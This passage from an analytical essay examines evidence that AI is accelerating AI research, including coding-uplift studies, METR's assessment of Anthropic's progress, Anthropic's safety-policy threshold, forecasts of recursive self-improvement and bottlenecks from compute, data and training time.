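At this stage, doubling the AI part raises output by 21%, about four-fifths of the 26% gain from increasing it without limit.

The gains shrink again when software reaches its users. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. That is the kind that matters for AI research, because an AI company can benefit from a training program it never releases.

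The measured effect is much smaller across programmers as a whole. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that it has raised the amount of code people contribute by only 3.6%. Many people in this group used AI little or not at all, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured the gain among adopters. Even so, the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much more work gets done.

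### From faster people to faster research

Suppose a research project takes 100 days from the first idea to a result that others can use. Writing code takes 40 of them, deciding what to try and interpreting the results takes 20, review by colleagues takes 10, and waiting for experiments takes 30. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, Amdahl's law gives:

speed-up = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/4) ≈ 1.4

The programmers have an uplift of 4 in their coding, but the project still takes 70 days. Other assumptions lead to these results:

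| Change | Days for the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding 4 times as fast | 70 | 1.4 |
| Coding 4 times as fast, but twice as much review | 80 | 1.25 |
| Coding 12 times as fast | 63 | 1.6 |
| All human work 12 times as fast, waiting unchanged | 36 | 2.8 |

Increasing the uplift in coding from fourfold to twelvefold saves less than seven more days. The effect of a reported gain of 12 depends heavily on what people mean by it. If it applies to everything they do, as in the last row, the project finishes almost three times as fast, and most of the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments.

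The extra review in the second row is realistic. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers took over some of this work, eventually checking 84% of pull requests. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than other changes of similar size by the same person.

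But they did not go through more rounds of review. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds. He and colleagues also found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, so cutting back on human review did not cause a sudden drop in quality, but problems that make code harder to change might take years to appear. In AI research, an uncaught mistake can also waste an expensive experiment or lead a team to believe a false result.

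Projects can overlap. While one experiment is running, a researcher can have an agent prepare the next, so a team may finish more projects a year even if each still takes 70 days. But if the chips are already busy, the extra experiments only make the queue longer, unless AI also helps researchers choose better experiments or make each one use less computing power.

Some of the extra code does little for research because it comes from easy tasks that people would once have skipped. Kwa (2026) gives examples from METR, where he works, such as a tool for drawing the connections between a project's tasks and a complete rework of a project's statistics for a single check.

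Kwa used an economic model to estimate the uplift to Anthropic's researchers from its reported eightfold increase in code per person. If coding took half their time before AI, and extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, the model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The eightfold figure may include a lot of padding. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Adjusting for padding, and for AI helping less with the code that matters most, lowers the uplift to about 2. Kwa settles on 2.5 and notes that some of his colleagues disagree. His model assumes that people divide their time sensibly, so it will overstate the gain if they write code with AI partly because it is fun.

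Even a correct uplift for researchers has to be converted into a pace of progress. Redwood Research assumes that progress in algorithms depends on the speed of labour to the power of 0.55 and on experiment compute to the power of 0.45. If everyone worked four times as fast with the same chips, algorithms would improve 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up:

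overall pace = 2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

Redwood's own guess of 1.55 for the speed of labour would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The exponents are guesses too. Redwood considers a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which means a fourfold uplift would make overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic was far more conservative in the system card, estimating that overall progress would double only if uplift were about ten times what it had observed. Redwood thinks an uplift of a little over 5 would be enough.

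By Redwood's formula, a true twelvefold speed-up of all human work would make progress about three times as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The comparison is loose, because AI was already helping before that date and the newest model was available for only part of the period. But if the formula is roughly right, the employees who reported a twelvefold gain either overestimated it or described only part of their work.

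## Records from inside AI companies

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve almost twice as fast as before is based mostly on the company's own records of how good each model was and what went into making it. AI companies rarely publish such records. Most of the figures they do release describe how much of the work AI does, which is little help in estimating how much faster the models improve as a result.

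### Code written by AI

The most widely quoted figure is the share of new code that AI writes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generated half of the new code at Google. Claude wrote 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

These percentages are comparable only if both companies count the same way. Suppose an agent makes nine changes of ten lines each and an engineer makes one change of 90 lines. AI has then written 90% of the changes but only half of the lines. A company also has to decide who wrote code that Claude drafted and an engineer reworked. Google and Anthropic each produced their own figures and sell AI coding tools, so they have a reason to choose a method that gives a high percentage.

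According to Anthropic's prospectus, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the second quarter, Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase relative to 2021–2024. The baselines differ, and the counting methods may too, but a jump from 8 to 45 within a few months is a sign that the volume of code no longer tracks the amount of useful work.

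The 45-fold figure is also hard to reconcile with the 90% figure. If Claude wrote 90% of the code, people wrote the other 10%, and 10% of 45 is 4.5. Each engineer would then be personally writing 4.5 times as much code as in 2024, while also supervising everything Claude wrote. The two figures probably measure different things.

Kwa's square-root formula, which turned the eightfold increase into an uplift of 2.8 for researchers, would now give 6.7. But it assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, which becomes harder to believe as the volume of code grows.

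### Work led by Claude

Anthropic's automation index comes closer to measuring research, since it estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model can read far more work records than a person can, but it may overrate Claude's contribution. If it overrated both months equally, the increase is still real even though the 26% figure is too high.

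The share of research work that Claude leads doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If the tasks Claude now leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none, then by Amdahl's law research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. So if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, much of the gain must come from work that people still lead with Claude's help, or from extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time to run.

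Some people have made bold extrapolations from this increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd, who projects that Claude will be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. A straight line through the two published figures reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. However, companies probably hand over the easiest tasks first, and the last few per cent would include deciding what to research.

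### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it also reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

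How much an agent's need for human help reduces its benefit depends on the kind of help. An agent that needs ten minutes of advice during a six-hour task still saves the researcher most of the six hours. If the researcher has to keep watching the agent to know when it needs advice, the saving is much smaller.

OpenAI also reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, and it may still be small. For example, it could have risen from 0.02% to 2%. The figure is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers use coding agents far more than they did, but weak evidence of how much those agents achieve.

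Ramez Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is under way, read OpenAI's data on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, agents at OpenAI are doing more work mainly because people use them more, and less because newer models are better researchers. OpenAI is more optimistic and says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

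### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Testing whether this use of AI makes models improve faster requires comparing the pace of improvement before and after it began. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough attempt so far. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

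They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some shortage would soon stop it. Anthropic gave them:

- benchmark scores for models it had not released
- historical data on algorithmic efficiency and training compute
- staff numbers, with notes on who was responsible for which advances
- staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on running AI agents
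- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with key employees

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. In a few cases the company held back information it considered too sensitive. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. They collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. Their help probably prevented many mistakes, but it also means METR saw much of the evidence as Anthropic's own experts understood it.

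METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

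### A steeper line since October 2025

The main evidence METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation compares how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR estimates an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An acceleration of 1.9 would mean, for example, that the index used to rise by 10 points a year and has since risen by 19. According to METR, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

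Three of the recent scores belong to unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. These scores matter a great deal because a company makes only a few major models a year. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The three unreleased models continue the steeper line, which makes it much less plausible that Claude Mythos was a single leap and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Thezvi writes that the released models alone would fit that account.

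The confidence interval accounts for noise in the data but not for errors in the method. METR therefore repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and with certain models left out. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that almost every version gave a figure of about two. According to Lorica, the full range was 1.1 to 2.9. METR's looser range of 1.3 to 3 is a better guide to the uncertainty than the interval around 1.9.

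### More computing power as an explanation

Anthropic has been using more and more computing power, which improves models even without new ideas. If training compute triples every year, it adds about the same number of points to the index every year. Compute could make the line steeper only by growing faster than before, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

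Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. If scores had been rising by 15 points a year and the rise then sped up 1.9-fold, to 28.5 points a year, getting the extra 13.5 points from compute alone would require roughly three more doublings every year. A company that used to triple its training compute each year would have to increase it 24-fold instead. METR had Anthropic's compute records, in which such a change would be obvious.

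METR's published statement covers only training compute. Companies also need chips for experiments and for running agents, and Anthropic has had much more money to spend on them. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, about 13 times as much as the year before, and it has made long-term commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to Mint.

Some of what METR credits to AI may therefore depend on this spending, because a company that can afford more chips can run more agents. AI still does the work and speeds up the research, but self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue after the supply of chips stopped growing. Data from a year when budgets grew rapidly cannot show whether it would.

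### AI's share of the extra pace

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but calls this estimate very uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in the pace of progress, not of all progress.

Take METR's round figure of twice the old pace. In one year, Anthropic makes the progress that used to take 24 months. It would have made 12 months of that at the old pace, which leaves 12 extra months. AI accounts for 80% of those, or 9.6 months, and other causes for 2.4. Without the additional help from AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. In general, if *a* is the total acceleration:

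speed-up from AI = *a* / (1 + 0.2 × (*a* − 1))

| Total acceleration | Pace without the extra help from AI | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.1 |

The table applies the 80% to every row for illustration, although METR gave it only for its best estimate. AI's full effect is probably somewhat larger than these figures, because Claude was already helping Anthropic's researchers during part of the comparison period.

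A speed-up of 1.7 is much less than the twelvefold gain that employees reported for themselves. By Redwood Research's formula, a speed-up of 1.7 would require everyone to do all their work about 3.5 times as fast.

Much of the case for the 80% seems to rest on ruling out other causes. Rodriguez says a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, because the line became steeper around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers also described the change in interviews, and one told METR that colleagues had found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once to "see what sticks".

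However, the timing of Claude's new abilities explains the start of the acceleration, in late 2025, less well than its continuation. METR itself thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic was fairly confident in its August 2026 risk report that the speed-up in 2025 came from factors other than AI. METR's more cautious statement, that AI is probably responsible for most of today's acceleration, has better support than the specific figure of 80%.

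Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by working with people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

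This is roughly the gradual process Cotra predicted when GPT-4 was a leading model, with acceleration well before full automation. It does not show that the loop can keep speeding up by itself. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, that would take about 15% more research effort for every point on the index.

### One big model, or a lasting change

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and large runs tend to produce a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds an acceleration of only about 1.4.

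Suppose again that the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. If 5 of the 19 points came from a single unusually large run, the underlying pace was 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Ord's objection is consistent with METR's long-run finding about compute, because training compute can grow at a steady average rate and still increase in large steps, one of which happened to fall within the past year.

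Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. This may well be true, but the unpublished evidence can't persuade anyone who has not seen it. The coming year's data will help show whether the faster pace is real and lasting. If Ord is right and the index rises by 14 points over the year, the average since October 2025 will fall to 16.5 points a year and the measured acceleration to about 1.65. If the faster pace continues, the measured acceleration will stay near 1.9.

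The measured acceleration also depends on which models are compared. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models. Catching up would make the raw figure less impressive, because a company that is behind can learn from what has already worked elsewhere.

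METR also accepts that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal year would have brought 12 points and the comparison period brought only 10, 19 points is 1.6 times the normal pace.

In April 2026, Epoch AI pointed to another possible cause of faster progress, the training of reasoning models, which greatly improved scores. This explains a change in October 2025 less well, because Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that February, in the middle of METR's comparison period. But developers kept expanding this kind of training, so it could still account for some of the later gains.

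The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data. According to Rodriguez, he had expected to cast doubt on it but came away convinced. His change of mind carries some weight because his own model of the feedback loop had left the question of acceleration open.

### Tasks with clear answers

The index consists mostly of tasks that a computer can grade, such as coding problems with a known solution. Scores on these tasks may rise faster than usefulness in ordinary work. For this reason, METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", and nobody has comparable measurements for less clearly specified work.

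The index could also miss progress. METR notes that mathematics scores have not sped up much, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A benchmark of questions with known answers cannot measure such successes.

The limitation is less serious for the feedback loop than it looks, because the loop needs only the narrow capabilities that speed up AI research.

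### Evidence the public cannot see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In exchange for its access, METR had agreed that Anthropic could remove any information not already public, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on the removed evidence.

Anthropic's reason for the cuts was that the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He called the details commercially sensitive and said that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap" to competitors, which would worsen the dangers METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from rivals, but a weaker one for keeping them from governments. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that the United States Congress subpoena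 Anthropic for the evidence, and thezvi backs the proposal.

Even the full evidence would not settle the debate. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about how to combine them. Scripps News also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

It is unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and fast progress attracts investors. But a finding of rapid acceleration also brought it closer to a limit in its own safety policy.

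### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies have safety policies that call for extra precautions once AI reaches certain levels of ability. Early versions focused on AI that could replace researchers entirely. One criticism in METR's May review (2026) of Anthropic's February risk report was that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI development could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

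Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, covers both cases. A single model meets the threshold if it could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Otherwise, Anthropic meets it by observing or expecting a doubling in the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the conditions for such a doubling:

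- One year has to bring as much progress as two years would at the baseline pace.
- The new pace has to be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- Greater acceleration has to seem likely if the trend continues.

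The condition about the fastest earlier progress prevents a slow period from being used as the comparison. It also makes METR's figure of 1.9 hard to apply, because METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, may not have had the fastest progress.

Within about three months, Anthropic's public position changed considerably:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
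| August | Risk report | Progress has accelerated by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | No sustained doubling |
| 2 November | Share prospectus, first amendment | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Share prospectus, second amendment | The company has met it, judging by what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

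The August statement was only just correct. METR also saw the private version of that report and calculated that its figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. Still, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

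Nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The interval around METR's estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so deciding whether the pace is just below or just above 2 requires judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, made that judgement before Anthropic did. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares METR's findings with the policy and concludes that the company had already crossed the threshold.

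The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible because the system card assesses one model, while the prospectus describes where Anthropic expects its research to go. Forecasts are useful here because benchmarks show that a model is unusually good only after the research behind it is finished. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

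However, a threshold that depends on forecasts is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that the filing does not name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them.

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. On 10 November it said only that it was "evaluating the implications". McCandlish had promised a report within weeks, with the company's own analysis of its pace and where it stood in relation to the policy. In a letter to investors, the founders also accepted that safe development might require slower capability gains, according to Playtech's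 *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

### Forecasts of acceleration

METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, says in its introduction that if recent trends hold, AI agents might match people at difficult, months-long research projects in under a decade. It says that some economic models predict a dramatic acceleration and that companies should prepare for one.

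Well-informed people still expected much less in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Even *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI research runs out of control, showed the pace doubling only in early 2027.

METR's report changed several forecasts. Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made him think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was much more likely within one to two years. Shlegeris now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Cotra thinks the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

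These forecasts depend on what happens to the pace next, about which a single measured doubling says little. Suppose Anthropic's pace is now twice the old one. Three possible continuations give very different results:

- If the pace stays at 2, the next three years bring six years of progress at the old rate.
- If it doubles again every year, with an average of 2 in the first year, 4 in the second and 8 in the third, they bring 14 years of progress.
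- If it doubles again after every two years' worth of old progress, the next doubling comes after 12 months, the one after that six months later, and then three months later. Within two years the sum has no limit, which is the mathematical explosion that Ord showed to be impossible when every round of improvement takes some minimum time.

Rodriguez illustrates the danger with a sequence in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. METR found no clear shortage that would prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding. It cannot rule out a much faster pace within six months, and thinks the acceleration itself may be increasing. But its published scores cover only one year at the new pace, which is too short to distinguish a lasting step up from the start of a runaway process.

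## What could slow the loop

Whether Anthropic's faster pace levels off or keeps rising depends on what runs short as AI does more of the research. Progress could slow because problems get harder, which the returns to research effort, *r*, already take into account. The simplest models of the loop leave out several other possible limits, including chips, data, time and the work that AI still does badly.

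### Chips for experiments

An automated researcher still has to test its ideas, and testing takes chips. Experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If the company had suddenly gained a hundred times as many researchers, they would have had to share the same chips.

How much the extra researchers help depends on whether labour and compute are *substitutes* or *complements*. They are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. For example, researchers might use less compute by designing smaller experiments or discarding weak ideas before testing them. Labour and compute are complements if every good idea eventually needs a large test, however carefully researchers have thought it through.

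The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If labour and compute count equally, the standard formula is:

research effort = (½ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With a fixed amount of compute, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |
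| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Redwood Research's formula for the pace of algorithmic progress, which gives labour and compute fixed exponents, assumes that σ is exactly 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyzed how σ affects a fully automated loop on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the loop can take off whenever *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and growth can become explosive only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. In that case, a constant human staff could have produced explosive growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A σ below 1 still allows a one-off gain, such as the doubling in the third row of the table.

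They estimated σ from the staff, wages, chips and chip prices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline version assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute:

log(compute / staff) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2.6% more compute per employee, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 2.6. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

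In their frontier-experiments version, what matters is how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models:

experiments = *x* × research compute / training compute

Here *x* is how many times smaller than full size an experiment can be and still be just as informative. If a run at a thousandth of full size is enough, *x* is 1,000. Each useful experiment needs more compute as frontier models grow. Better algorithms do not offset this, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the frontier model in the same proportion. This version estimates σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, where extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

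The answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to staff, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so quickly. Companies moved their spending towards compute, as they would if it could replace staff. They also spent a growing share of their money on experiments despite the rising price, as they would if they could not do without them.

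The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The 90% figure implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor everywhere, only the constant in the equation would change. If the true ratio changed over the decade, the estimates of σ could be badly wrong, especially in the frontier-experiments version, which in effect assumes that the number of experiments never changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of that version's equation, which helps explain why it fits the data almost perfectly.

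The baseline version has better data, but taking the size of frontier models into account lowered its estimate from 2.58 to about zero. If the baseline version were right, the estimate should hardly have changed.

Chan and colleagues conclude that compute would prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to frontier models, but that nobody knows whether they must. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and more research might improve these predictions. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, *x* would then rise as AI got better, so the same chips would support more useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic result assumes that *x* stays fixed.

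### Settling the compute question

The most direct test would be the randomised experiment with labour and compute that Cunningham and colleagues propose. They suggest using AI labour to make it cheaper. For instance, a company could let some teams spend ten times as much on agents while keeping their experiment compute the same. With the equal weights in the table, these teams would get 4.6 times as much done if σ were 2.58, and 1.8 times as much if σ were 0.5. The agents would have to be good enough to count as extra researchers, or the test would mostly measure the agents' weaknesses.

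Their other proposal, to ask research managers how doubling staff or compute would affect progress, would be cheaper still. But doubling labour alone would multiply effort by 1.47 if σ is 2.58, by 1.41 if it is 1 and by 1.33 if it is 0.5. Managers can hardly guess precisely enough to distinguish these cases, so questions about tenfold changes would be more useful.

Finding out whether experiments must grow with frontier models would take a separate test. Companies could start by checking their own records to see how small an experiment could be and still correctly predict which ideas worked at full size. If that minimum has stayed at, say, a thousandth of the size of the largest model, experiments have needed more compute as models have grown. If a run of the same absolute size is as informative as it was five years ago, the baseline version is more accurate.

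### Algorithms that need bigger models

Even if researchers can find better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, those algorithms may not produce much better models, because some improvements help mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which brings large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small ones with little. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute most of the efficiency gains to the transformer's replacement of an older architecture, the LSTM. But many of the other improvements they tested helped about as much at small scale as at large. Their paper is also the source of the estimate that pretraining becomes 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest.

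The usual models multiply algorithmic efficiency *A* by training compute *T*, so a tenfold better algorithm is worth as much as ten times the compute at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider Gundlach's evidence conclusive against this. To show what could happen instead, they describe an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

The term min(*A*, *T*) is whichever of the two is smaller, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to make use of them. For example:

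| Training compute *T* | Algorithms *A* | Capability if it equals *A* × *T* | Capability in the extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

The first tenfold improvement in algorithms makes the model ten times as capable, but the second adds nothing. Capability stays at *T*², or 10,000, until the company gets more chips. Automated researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but the next model would be no better at research.

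This problem also affects the estimate that the loop needs about 15% more research effort per index point to speed up by itself. That figure assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score as much as doubling training compute does. Public data show the effect of compute, but better algorithms could have a different effect if their benefit depends on scale.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation for Gundlach's finding. Companies may have found algorithms that work at large scale because they were building larger models every year. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed more chips than they would ever have, and no way to test them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers could look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent, but nobody knows how much improvement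 is possible.

For now, companies are still adding chips quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it kept growing 4.5-fold a year, it would be 91 times as large in three years, which would require enormous amounts of money and power. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years.

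Companies also have to commit money before they know how much they will earn. The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said he would not buy $1 trillion of compute a year in 2027 because the company would go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold. If the amount of compute limited progress, the loop would therefore depend on customers and investors, even if AI did all of the research.

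### Data

Language models learn from text written by people, who do not write faster when AI research speeds up. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Paying experts to write examples helps for now, but they may struggle to demonstrate skills beyond their own.

In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". He thinks much of what economists credit to better algorithms came from better training data. Cunningham and colleagues count as data progress everything from better filtering of web pages to the large sums companies now spend on post-training data. If Millidge is right, agents that can only rewrite training code would miss the main source of past gains.

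Some of those gains would also be hard to repeat. Filtering seems to give a one-time boost, since a company can remove the worst pages only once. Post-training data looks more promising because AI can help produce it. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good reinforcement learning environments, and that AI systems could help design future ones.

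Research by Ho and colleagues from 2024 found that most algorithmic progress made better use of the available data, so that the same text could produce a better model. If a company's text supply stayed fixed but its methods got twice as much out of each page every year, then after three years its models could learn as much as they once would have from eight times the text. A shortage of human text would then matter much less.

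Automatically checked tasks reduce the need for human-written text in mathematics, coding and the parts of AI research that a program can score. But no program can reliably judge whether a research question is interesting.

Training on AI-written text without such checks risks model collapse, which a reader's comment on *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* mentions. Models trained repeatedly on AI output gradually lose the rarer parts of what they learned. Automatic checks keep out wrong answers but do not by themselves preserve variety. If 99 of 100 correct solutions use the same method, a model trained on them will rarely try another.

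Data therefore looks like a weaker limit on the skills the loop needs most than on AI's abilities overall. It could still slow the loop if better research judgement requires many examples of long projects, because a six-month project provides feedback much more slowly than a six-minute coding exercise.

### Time and work that has to happen in order

Adding researchers cannot make some processes finish sooner. Chan and colleagues consider training runs, which can last three months or more, the most important of these. Suppose a company spends three months on research for each new model and another three training it. If AI made the research ten times as fast, a new model would take 3.3 months instead of six, so development would be only 1.8 times as fast.

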